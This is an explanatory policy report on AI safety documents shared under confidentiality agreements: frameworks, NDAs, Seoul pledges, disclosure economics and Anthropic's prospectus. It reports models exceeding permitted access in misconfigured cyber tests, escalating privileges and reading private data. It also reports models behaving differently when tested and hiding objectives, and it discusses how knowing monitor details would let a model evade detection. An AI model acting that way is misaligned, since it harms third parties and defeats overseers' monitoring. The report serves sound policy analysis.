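# AI safety documents shared only under confidentiality agreements: who sees them, and what can be checked

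## What safety documents exist and who gets to see them

Companies that build advanced AI models produce safety documentation, which describes the dangers they test for, the test results, the safeguards they use and what they did when something failed. Some of it is public. The rest stays inside the company or goes to a few recipients, such as investors, large customers, outside testers or government offices, who have usually promised to keep it confidential. This promise is often a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient agrees not to share the information or use it for other purposes.

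A company may claim that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, but show the evidence only to people who have agreed not to share it. How far to trust the claim then depends on which document supports it, who has read the full version, and what those readers could check. The largest developers usually publish a document and withhold a fuller version or some of the details.

### The documents

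A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need stronger protection. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. A framework consists mostly of promises about models that may not exist yet, so it contains few test results.

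A developer releases a system card with a new model to summarise the tests and their results, the safeguards and the known limits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed transparency rules that would require companies to publish a system card or similar document whenever they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an old one. In a risk report, a company uses the test results to argue for a conclusion about how much danger its current models pose, sometimes including models that only its own staff use. The report often has a public and a private version. Names vary, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, calls its equivalent a model report.

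A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Engineers in older hazardous industries relied on safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. An incident report describes what happened in a single failure, whom it harmed, what caused it and what the company changed. A security audit examines how well a company protects its computers and data, including the model weights, which are the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run the model.

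Any of these documents can mix claims about results with details of safety architecture, the design of the safeguards. "The model failed all fifty attempts at the test intrusion" reports a result. "The monitor samples one session in ten and flags these patterns" describes architecture, and an attacker could use it. The usual reasons for secrecy are stronger for architecture than for results, but a reader who sees only results cannot judge whether the safeguards would hold.

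Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include measures to protect model weights. But companies rarely disclose what they invest in this protection, so the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies twice a year, does not assess it. A company can therefore promise publicly to protect its weights without the public being able to check whether it does.

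Companies also differ in what they publish. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, and the other seven publish none for their deployed models. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its web and mobile apps but not for the interface that software developers use, and the programmer Simon Willison found that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI posts its prompts in a public code repository but received a failing grade overall, so openness about one layer of the safeguards is a poor guide to the rest.

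### What an NDA does

An NDA can run in one direction, from a discloser to a recipient, or it can be mutual and bind both sides. This invented clause has the usual working parts:

> The Recipient shall keep the Risk Report confidential, shall use it only to decide whether to invest in the Company, and may show it only to employees and advisers who need it for that decision and have accepted the same duties. These duties last for three years. If the Recipient breaches them, the Company may seek an injunction as well as damages.

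The clause binds the recipient and, through the recipient, the employees and advisers who see the report. It does not bind a reporter who gets the report another way, because the reporter has made no promise to the company, though trade-secret law may still apply.

In this case the confidential material is one named document, but many contracts cover more. Older terms of service from Mistral AI, a French developer, begin their definition of confidential information with "any and all information, in any medium" that one party provides to the other. Agreements commonly exclude information that is already public, that the recipient already knew, or that the recipient lawfully learns from someone else.

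The permitted-use clause matters most for safety. Under it, an investor who reads an alarming test result may refuse to invest or ask for a lower price, but may not warn the company's customers or give the result to a researcher who could judge whether the test was sound. The law overrides these restrictions in some situations.

The duties in the example end after three years, while other agreements protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Expiry is of limited help to the public, since a three-year-old risk report describes models that the company has probably replaced. Damages compensate the discloser for a loss, and an injunction is a court order to stop the disclosure. Companies that share documents tend to want both remedies, because money cannot make a published document secret again.

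Confidentiality terms can also impose security duties. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require a customer with access to model weights to protect them at least as strictly as its own confidential information of similar sensitivity. If someone gains unauthorised access, the customer must notify Mistral immediately and give the time of the incident and the model affected.

An ordinary NDA does not require the disclosing party to share any particular document, and it seldom guarantees that what they do share is complete or correct.

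### Who receives what

The table gives the usual pattern. Individual companies depart from it, and later sections take up each private channel in turn.

| Audience | What it usually receives | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework, system card, public version of a risk report, accounts of misuse that the company chooses to publish | None |
| Customers | The public documents, plus security documentation and audit reports on request | NDA, or confidentiality terms in the service contract |
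| Investors | Documents and answers supplied during due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money | NDA |
| Outside evaluators | Access to a model, sometimes before release, and some internal methods or results | Contract that also settles what the evaluator may publish |
| Regulators | Incident reports, summaries of risk assessments, and fuller documents where a law or agreement provides for them | Legal duty or voluntary agreement, with limits on onward disclosure |

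The investor row is based on ordinary practice in company finance, which is little evidence of what any AI developer has shown its backers. The customer row has firmer support. The *NDA* page of Future AGI, a small vendor of AI tools, offers prospective customers and partners a mutual confidentiality agreement. It covers safety-related material such as security documentation, audit reports and compliance records, along with commercial information such as prices and product plans.

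What governments receive depends on company policy as well as law. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Meta promises to give authorities, "as appropriate", a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI said in its response to the Future of Life Institute survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. Where the law requires companies to report, they must do so regardless of their own policies.

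Developers also share some safety information with their rivals. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that members had done so, but it did not disclose which firms had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered.

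### What companies promised at Seoul

The closest thing to an agreed norm here is a set of voluntary pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that sixteen companies had accepted them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR puts the number of later signatories at four. Britain had already asked companies to publish their safety policies, and the UK government wrote *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to support that request.

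Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the companies' pledges in a UK government press release, saying they would ensure "transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI". The text of the pledges, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, qualifies this. Under paragraph VII, companies will be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, except where openness would raise risk or expose commercially sensitive details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold, where appropriate, with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body appointed for the purpose. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described the transparency pledge as limited because of the exception.

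The paragraph makes publication the default and requires a reason for departing from it. No outside body weighs commercial harm against public benefit, so that judgment is left to the company. The exception could mean that any increase in risk justifies withholding information, or that only a disproportionate increase does. "Trusted actors" is undefined. It includes home governments (those of the country where a company has its headquarters) and could stretch to an evaluator or perhaps a large investor. The commitment to share information with trusted actors is also weaker, since it uses "should" where the commitment to the public uses "will". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses one part of what the pledges leave open, the stage before a model is finished.

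Two other passages limit secrecy. The opening paragraph commits every signatory to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in early 2025, and that promise does not include the exception in paragraph VII. On a plain reading, a company may withhold sensitive details of how it applies its framework but may not keep the whole framework private. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that relies on confidential review should at least disclose that the review takes place.

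### What the signatories have published

By December 2025, well after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The twelve also exclude IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

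The Future of Life Institute looked again in 2026, at nine companies, fewer than before, using evidence up to 3 June. Five had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had signed at Seoul but still had not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had neither signed nor published. The index lists the Anthropic and Meta frameworks as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume company statements are truthful.

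Grades for the five published frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. Reviewers objected that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders cannot tell, even from a published framework, what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

Publication does, however, let outsiders compare frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which requires access to the texts. Outsiders can also compare successive versions of a framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, starting in September 2023, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. Because the earlier texts remain available, reviewers for the index could see that Anthropic had retreated from its promise to pause unilaterally,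 and criticised the company for it. If Anthropic had shared the framework only with investors under an NDA, it could have made the same change without leaving a public record.

### Does any developer offer its safety documents only under NDA?

There is no reliable public example of a frontier developer saying it shares all its safety documentation only under an NDA. The closest arrangement is at Future AGI, which has an agreement covering its security papers. But Future AGI sells AI tools and does not build frontier models, and having such an agreement does not mean that nobody may see the papers without signing it.

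Mistral signed the AI safety commitments at Seoul but has published no safety framework. Its deployment terms make model weights confidential, which is different from offering safety documents in private. According to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, a record of the company's disclosures, Mistral states that it does not provide information about its training data, with no offer to show it to those who sign a confidentiality agreement. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter commits developers of models with systemic risk to adopt a safety framework. Mistral may therefore have a private framework, and European officials may have read it, but neither can be determined from the public record.

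A company that has published no safety framework may not have written one, may have written one and kept it in-house, or may have shown it to selected outsiders. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some NDAs also forbid the parties to mention that the agreement exists, so the lack of a named example is only weak evidence that no developer shares its framework solely under NDA.

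## Why companies keep safety details confidential

Companies have five common reasons for withholding safety details. Publication could help attackers, give away a commercial advantage, push rivals to move faster, expose customers or supply evidence for lawsuits. Each reason is sometimes sound but applies only to some kinds of document. A company can use a good reason for withholding one page to justify withholding the whole report.

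### The reasons and the objections to them

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that safety details could help attackers. This applies mostly to security audits and the parts of a risk report that describe safety architecture. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers the models that developers use for their own research and engineering, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that details of monitoring systems, classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests or outputs) and protections against theft could reveal weak points. A model that pursues goals its developer did not intend could also use a description of its monitoring to avoid detection.

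Some details help an attacker much more than others. If a monitor checks one session in ten at random, an attacker who knows the rate still cannot tell which sessions it will check, and has only about a one in three chance of getting through ten sessions without a check. Knowing which patterns the monitor flags would let the attacker avoid them every time.

Secrecy also hides flaws from people who would report them, as happened with the secret radio ciphers described in a later section. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that experience in computer security is a reason not to rely on obscurity. It favors publishing general accounts of risk but holding back specific vulnerabilities until the people who can fix them have had notice. In one test by an outside expert, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's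 internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Because Rein had private access, his work supports giving experts access but is little evidence about whether Anthropic should publish the designs.

Companies withhold details of their training methods, how they divide computing power between projects and how they use their models to build new ones in order to protect their commercial advantage. From these details, a rival could learn of a new training run well before release. Companies can often limit the commercial harm by publishing after a delay or giving rough figures, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Companies also volunteer such information when it suits them. Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI has described using Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug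 training runs.

Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. This seems right, but it does not apply to new methods, and outsiders cannot tell whether a redacted passage described one. Companies can also invoke trade-secret law, and a later section covers the litigation.

The worry about speeding up rivals is different because the harm falls on the public. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power into automating its own research, others may feel they must do the same and spend less time on safety. This worry applies to a risk report's capability results and its figures on computing power. If a company cannot summarise such figures safely, Charnock and colleagues would have it send them only to regulators or to readers under an NDA.

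However, companies already announce powerful models for commercial reasons. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. Publishing a few more pages about safety tests would probably add little to the pressure on rivals. Bommasani and colleagues expect public disclosure to start a "race to the top" on safety. But disclosure could also lower standards, since a company that reads about a rival's weaker practices may use them to excuse its own.

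Customer privacy matters mainly for incident reports and accounts of misuse, which may quote users' conversations or identify a business that suffered a breach. It is a good reason to redact an incident report, and removing names and grouping incidents is usually enough to protect customers unless only one fits the description. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold test results. Most of the information that Bommasani and colleagues want companies to publish contains no personal data, though they make an exception for internal training data and detailed usage records.

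Companies have a legal reason to keep incident histories, failed stress tests and records of safety decisions confidential, because a lawyer could use them to show that a company knew about a danger and did too little. In *Catastrophic Liability*, however, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that good records protect a responsible developer. American courts ask whether a company's conduct was reasonable, and following common practice is not a full defence. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat operator for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. Thorough records can show that a developer did more than the rest of its industry. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security, involving judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that such records can reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to get.

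This is better evidence for keeping records than for publishing them, since a company can show its files to an insurer or a court without making them public. It also does little to reassure a company whose files show that it ignored warnings. METR has also warned, and Charnock and colleagues repeat, that a developer that must publish whatever it finds about its own practices may investigate them less thoroughly. Confidential review can make a company more willing to be candid, but it also lets the company hide embarrassing findings from the public.

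### Which details are dangerous and which are useful

A single risk report can contain all these kinds of material, so it makes sense to decide separately whether to publish each part. Nobody has measured the harm from publishing each part, and the ratings below are rough.

| Content | Harm from publication | Value to an outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Low for overall scores; high if the details would teach someone to build a weapon or carry out an attack | High |
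| Risk thresholds | Low | High, because results mean little without them |
| Incident history | Low to medium, once the company has fixed the flaw and removed customers' names | High |
| Monitoring design | Low for the share of activity covered; high for flagged patterns and known gaps | High |
| Security controls | High for specific weaknesses; lower for a general description | Medium to high |
| Training details | Low for general alignment methods; commercially high for new techniques and computing plans | Medium |

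Risk thresholds are the easiest safety details to publish. Test results and incident histories usually need some redaction but are still useful. Monitoring and security details are the hardest. Suppose a company reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks. Someone evaluating that claim needs to know how realistic the attacks were and what the five missed attacks had in common, but an attacker could use the information about the misses to evade the monitor.

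Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model tends to behave, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. A description of a safeguard such as a classifier may expose a specific weakness, which a description of alignment training rarely does. So knowing that information is about safety measures is not enough to decide whether a company should withhold it.

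They also pick four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones
- what safeguards it has in place
- what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Three of the four concern oversight or safeguards, where publication can be most dangerous, so the proposal depends on general answers being useful. This is plausible for human review, since a judge can learn a good deal from a percentage that is of little use to an attacker. It is less plausible for classifiers, because a company can truthfully describe a weak classifier and a strong one in the same general terms.

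Companies have disclosed more about risks than about what they do to mitigate them. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on their public disclosures. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for mitigations. Either security concerns or weak mitigations could explain the gap.

### Why silence can pay

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and decides whether to reveal it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can stay silent or be vague. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller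 promises nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by revealing the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but not misreport it. If disclosure is free and buyers can detect that he is withholding data, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the data are very unfavourable, so he discloses everything.

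Suppose each AI company has a safety quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and investors pay more for safer companies. They value a company at its true quality if it publishes that quality, and at the average of all silent companies if it doesn't. If only companies above 80 publish, the silent average is 40, so every company between 40 and 80 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent average falls to 20, and companies between 20 and 40 have the same reason to publish. This process, known as unravelling, continues until investors assume that any silent company has the worst possible quality.

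A cost of publishing stops the process, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simplified version of his model. Call the cost c. It might be what rivals learn from the document or the damage attackers do with it. Let T be the quality at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it gets T − c. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of the companies between 0 and T, which is T/2. Setting these equal gives

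T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With c = 20, the threshold is 40 and investors value a silent company at 20. A company of quality 70 publishes because it gets 50 by doing so, while a company of quality 30 stays silent because publishing would get it only 10. The silent group includes companies of quality 35, which are safer than investors assume, and companies of quality 5, which are much less safe than they assume. If c is 50 or more, nobody publishes and investors value every company at 50.

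*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold for disclosure also falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. By this logic, more companies would publish if they used standard safety tests with clear scores than if they used loosely worded assessments.

A company that did not yet know its own quality would prefer that nobody published, because investors would then value it at 50 on average. With voluntary publication and c = 20, 60% of companies publish and pay the cost, which lowers the average payoff to 38. Smith points out that the effect on society may differ, because when publishing hurts a company by letting others learn something, those others may benefit. A company's dislike of a disclosure rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule does harm overall.

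### When investors have already read the document

If investors can read the document privately under an NDA without reducing the company's payoff, they value a company of quality 70 at 70 whether or not it publishes. Publishing would reduce its payoff to 50, so it stays silent in public. Every other company also stays silent, including one of quality 100. The public therefore learns nothing from silence, and its best guess about any company is the overall average of 50.

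Most companies also depend on the opinion of people who have not read the document, such as customers, recruits and voters. Let w be the share of a company's payoff that depends on that opinion. Publishing still costs c but now improves only that share, so at the threshold T, w(T − T/2) = c, and the threshold becomes 2c/w.

With c = 20 and w = 1/2, the threshold rises from 40 to 80. If the company of quality 70 stays silent, investors value it at 70 and the public at 40, for an average of 55. It would get only 50 by publishing, so it stays silent, although it would have published if no investor had seen the document. When the uninformed public accounts for 40% of the payoff or less, even the safest company gains nothing by publishing.

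These results depend on several assumptions that could fail for AI companies. Grossman assumed that readers can easily check a disclosure. He contrasted the weight of a diamond with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to understand. A monitoring design is more like the doctor's research. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to confirm a safety report without access to the company's models and surrounding systems.

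The basic model also assumes that everyone knows the company has something to disclose. Smith describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which a company may have no information, so its silence is ambiguous. If there is an even chance that a company never ran the tests, companies with results below about 41 stay silent even when publishing is free. A developer that has published no safety framework, and may not have written one, is in a similar position. The ambiguity also gives a company that expects bad results a reason not to test.

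Another weakness is that the cost, c, is the same for every company. Disclosure may give rivals more to copy if a company's safeguards are excellent, or show attackers more holes if they are poor. The cost may even disappear if good news about a company discourages its rivals. Publishing then helps the company with investors and against competitors, so unravelling returns. Managers also care about more than their company's current valuation. Smith cites research in which companies disclosed bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.

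The part of the argument about private readers needs more assumptions. It assumes that investors understand the document and price the risk correctly, but they can lose only what they invested, while an accident could do far greater harm to other people. It also assumes that the public can't learn anything from what investors do. If several well-informed investors suddenly withdrew, outsiders might guess why, although funding rounds fail for many reasons.

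### Public disclosure or expert readers

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill that would have made developers' safety practices more transparent. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure over disclosure to a few private recipients. They write that citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, and that governments have limited resources. Public disclosure also lets all these groups work from the same facts, which makes someone more likely to act on them.

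Bommasani and colleagues support the argument with the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute wrote a report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, linking rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the petroleum institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. This is good evidence against letting an industry keep its research to itself, but weaker evidence against confidential disclosure, because it doesn't show what would have happened if a regulator or independent expert had seen the research in time. Bommasani and colleagues think outside risk assessment could have helped, and they accept that a government agency or certified auditor is sometimes the right audience.

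Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more weight on expert readers. They argue that many safety and security details are "legitimately confidential", and that a layperson could not interpret them anyway. Public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened a bad result. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential evidence and publish a summary or redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models or promote auditing, so they have a professional interest in this proposal. Still, the proposal deals with the list of missed attacks better than full publication or full secrecy would.

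The two positions overlap a good deal, and Bommasani is an author of both works. Bommasani and colleagues start from public disclosure and allow exceptions, while Brundage and colleagues start from the confidential evidence and ask who can judge it. Both approaches give the public something, such as the facts themselves or an independent expert's conclusion, but an investor who reads a risk report under an NDA has no duty to give the public either.

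## What investors are told

Investors can ask to see a company's safety documents before they invest, and can decline to invest if the company refuses. How much the law adds to this bargaining power depends on the company's stage of fundraising. In the United States, a company usually begins by selling shares privately. To sell shares to the public, it sends a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and later publishes it. After the sale, it must follow the rules for listed companies. Anthropic had gone through all of these stages by November 2026.

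| Stage | Who sees safety information | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | Investors and their advisers, usually under an NDA | No safety document is compulsory, but anti-fraud rules cover whatever the company tells investors |
| Confidential draft prospectus | SEC staff, and the company's lawyers, auditors and banks | The company must publish the draft at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares |
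| Public prospectus | Everyone | The company must describe the material risks of the investment and is liable for false statements |
| Listed company | Everyone, through regular reports, and selected readers under an NDA | Regulation FD limits private disclosure, and insider-trading law limits what the readers may do |

### Private funding rounds

In a private funding round, the company usually gives investors who have signed an NDA access to a data room, an online folder of contracts, accounts and other records. The investors read the files and question the managers. Most rounds rely on an exemption from SEC registration for sales to institutions and wealthy individuals. The exemption doesn't require the company to give these buyers any particular document. The company files a short public notice, Form D, which includes the sum raised and the names of executives but nothing about product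 safety.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion of capital by the end of June 2026, four months before it published a prospectus, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. There is no public account of which safety documents the investors who provided that capital read.

Anti-fraud rules still apply when investors are given information under an NDA. The main one, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers the purchase or sale of any security, whether or not the company is listed. It forbids misstating a material fact, or leaving one out if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to the investment decision. A contract term that waived the investor's protection under these rules would be void.

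But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. If a developer tells investors that its monitor caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks, while knowing that its staff removed the hardest attacks from the test, this is probably a half-truth. If the developer says nothing about monitoring, it has probably not broken the rule, however bad the monitor is. Careful investors therefore ask specific questions and have the answers written into the purchase contract as warranties, so that they can claim damages for a false answer without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

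Without a warranty, an investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. Only people who bought or sold the securities can bring such a suit, though the government can also enforce the rule. Someone injured in an accident has no claim under the rule, even if the company lied to investors about the safeguard that failed.

### What Theranos's investors missed

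Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from private investors, mostly between 2013 and 2015. In March 2018, the SEC filed a complaint alleging that the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had obtained the money by fraud. They claimed their machine could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the complaint, the machine handled about a dozen of the more than 200 tests the company offered. Theranos did most of the rest on other manufacturers' equipment, some of which it had modified.

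Theranos investors checked the company by reading the materials it gave them and, in some cases, giving blood at a demonstration. The SEC alleged that Theranos showed them its own machine but often tested their blood on commercial analysers. Theranos also told investors that the US military was using its technology in Afghanistan and that revenue would exceed $100 million in 2014. The military had never deployed the technology, and revenue from operations that year was little more than $100,000.

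The investors were wrong to rely on evidence that Theranos controlled. They could have asked the Defense Department about Afghanistan, or had the same person's blood tested by both Theranos and an ordinary laboratory. Google Ventures, an investment firm, got its most useful evidence by sending an employee to try the test at a pharmacy, as any customer could, and decided not to invest.

A developer could mislead investors about a safeguard in much the same way, by choosing which attacks to run while they watch. Theranos is an extreme case, and one fraud isn't enough to estimate how often due diligence fails, but it shows that an NDA and a large investment don't guarantee that anyone has tested the central claim.

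The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the problems at Theranos in October 2015 with help from former employees, and federal inspectors then found serious faults in the company's laboratory. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of its machines' results, which patients and doctors had relied on. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges of defrauding patients.

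### The confidential draft

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The announcement was a few sentences long and gave no price or number of shares. SEC staff read such a draft and may ask the company to support its claims or say more about particular risks. The company may also gauge interest among large institutional investors at this stage, and anti-fraud rules apply to what it tells them.

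This confidentiality ends if the company goes ahead with the offering. Under SEC policy, it must publish the draft and any amendments at least 15 days before the road show, the series of meetings where it markets the shares. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later, on 10 November. A company that abandons its offering before the public filing can keep the draft private.

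Publication lets outsiders see how the text changed during the review. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares the first draft and five confidential amendments with the public version, and finds that a table of contractual obligations was blank in all of them. Anthropic filled it in a week after the public filing, listing $895.4 billion of commitments. Anyone could use the same method to find out when a safety incident was first added to the risk section. The SEC also normally releases its correspondence with the company, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. These letters should show whether SEC staff asked about safety or only about the accounts.

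Reporters saw parts of the draft before the public did. Reuters obtained a confidential version in which about 80 of 261 pages dealt with risk. The *Wall Street Journal* also saw a draft and reported, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that the risks ranged from sophisticated cyberattacks to possible blackmail by uncontrolled models. It added that Anthropic was uncertain how to prevent its models from causing harm or protect itself from the resulting liability. An outsider could not have learned from these broad categories what had gone wrong inside the company.

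### What the public prospectus added

About 94 of the 335 pages in the public version cover risk. That is 14 more than in the version Reuters saw, but if the two page counts cover the same parts, risk's share of the document fell from about 31% to 28%. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The SEC asks for a concise discussion and requires a summary if it runs past 15 pages, so length is not necessarily a sign of candour.

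The rules for a public prospectus are stricter than those for a data room. The company has to discuss the material risks of the investment. If the prospectus contains a material false statement, or omits a material fact that the rules require, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Buyers can recover no more than they paid for the shares. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question the managers.

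No regulator vouches for the accuracy of the prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Independent auditors must examine the annual accounts, but the law requires no equivalent audit of what the company writes about its safety tests.

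Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) counts at least four risks in the filing that had already happened in 2026. The most striking, on page 48, involved cybersecurity tests designed by an outside partner. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access during the tests, but a configuration error left them connected. Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, given an impossible task, found a stored password, made itself an administrator of someone else's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information.

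Reuters called these failures "previously undisclosed" in a report that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This seems to be wrong about the incidents themselves, though some details, such as the length of the sessions, may have been new. Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which Reuters itself covered in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Together these match the count of four in the prospectus, if the September incident involved a different model.

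The prospectus mentions that Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had already reported both steps on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The prospectus also repeats the company's own conclusion that the models had not coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight, a claim that investors, like the public, had to take on trust.

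The delay in training appears to be new information. On page 52, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently put off the pre-training of a new base model (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) for more than a month. In the passage that Infobae quotes, Anthropic describes a decision to delay training, though Reuters reported in its headline that the company halted it. Anthropic delayed the training to better protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft, not in response to the test incidents. It warned that it might delay any stage of training again if it lacked confidence in its safeguards, and that such pauses could cost it revenue and let competitors get ahead.

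Such a delay is material to investors because of its commercial effect. A system card could easily omit a month's wait before training began. In this case, a document written for investors gave the public useful information about how the company makes safety decisions.

Other passages describe limits to what Anthropic knows. It measures the pace of its progress partly with lagging indicators, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. It acknowledges that its models behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These admissions are a reason to put less weight on reassuring test results,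 including Anthropic's own. To judge how much less, a reader would need the size of the effect and the tests that revealed it.

Risk sections can mislead investors by overstating dangers or by understating them. Companies list every danger they can think of because a warning helps protect them if investors later sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, who notes that sprawling lists are common. But a prospectus is also a sales document, and Thezvi argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats keeping models aligned with human intentions as mostly an ordinary engineering problem.

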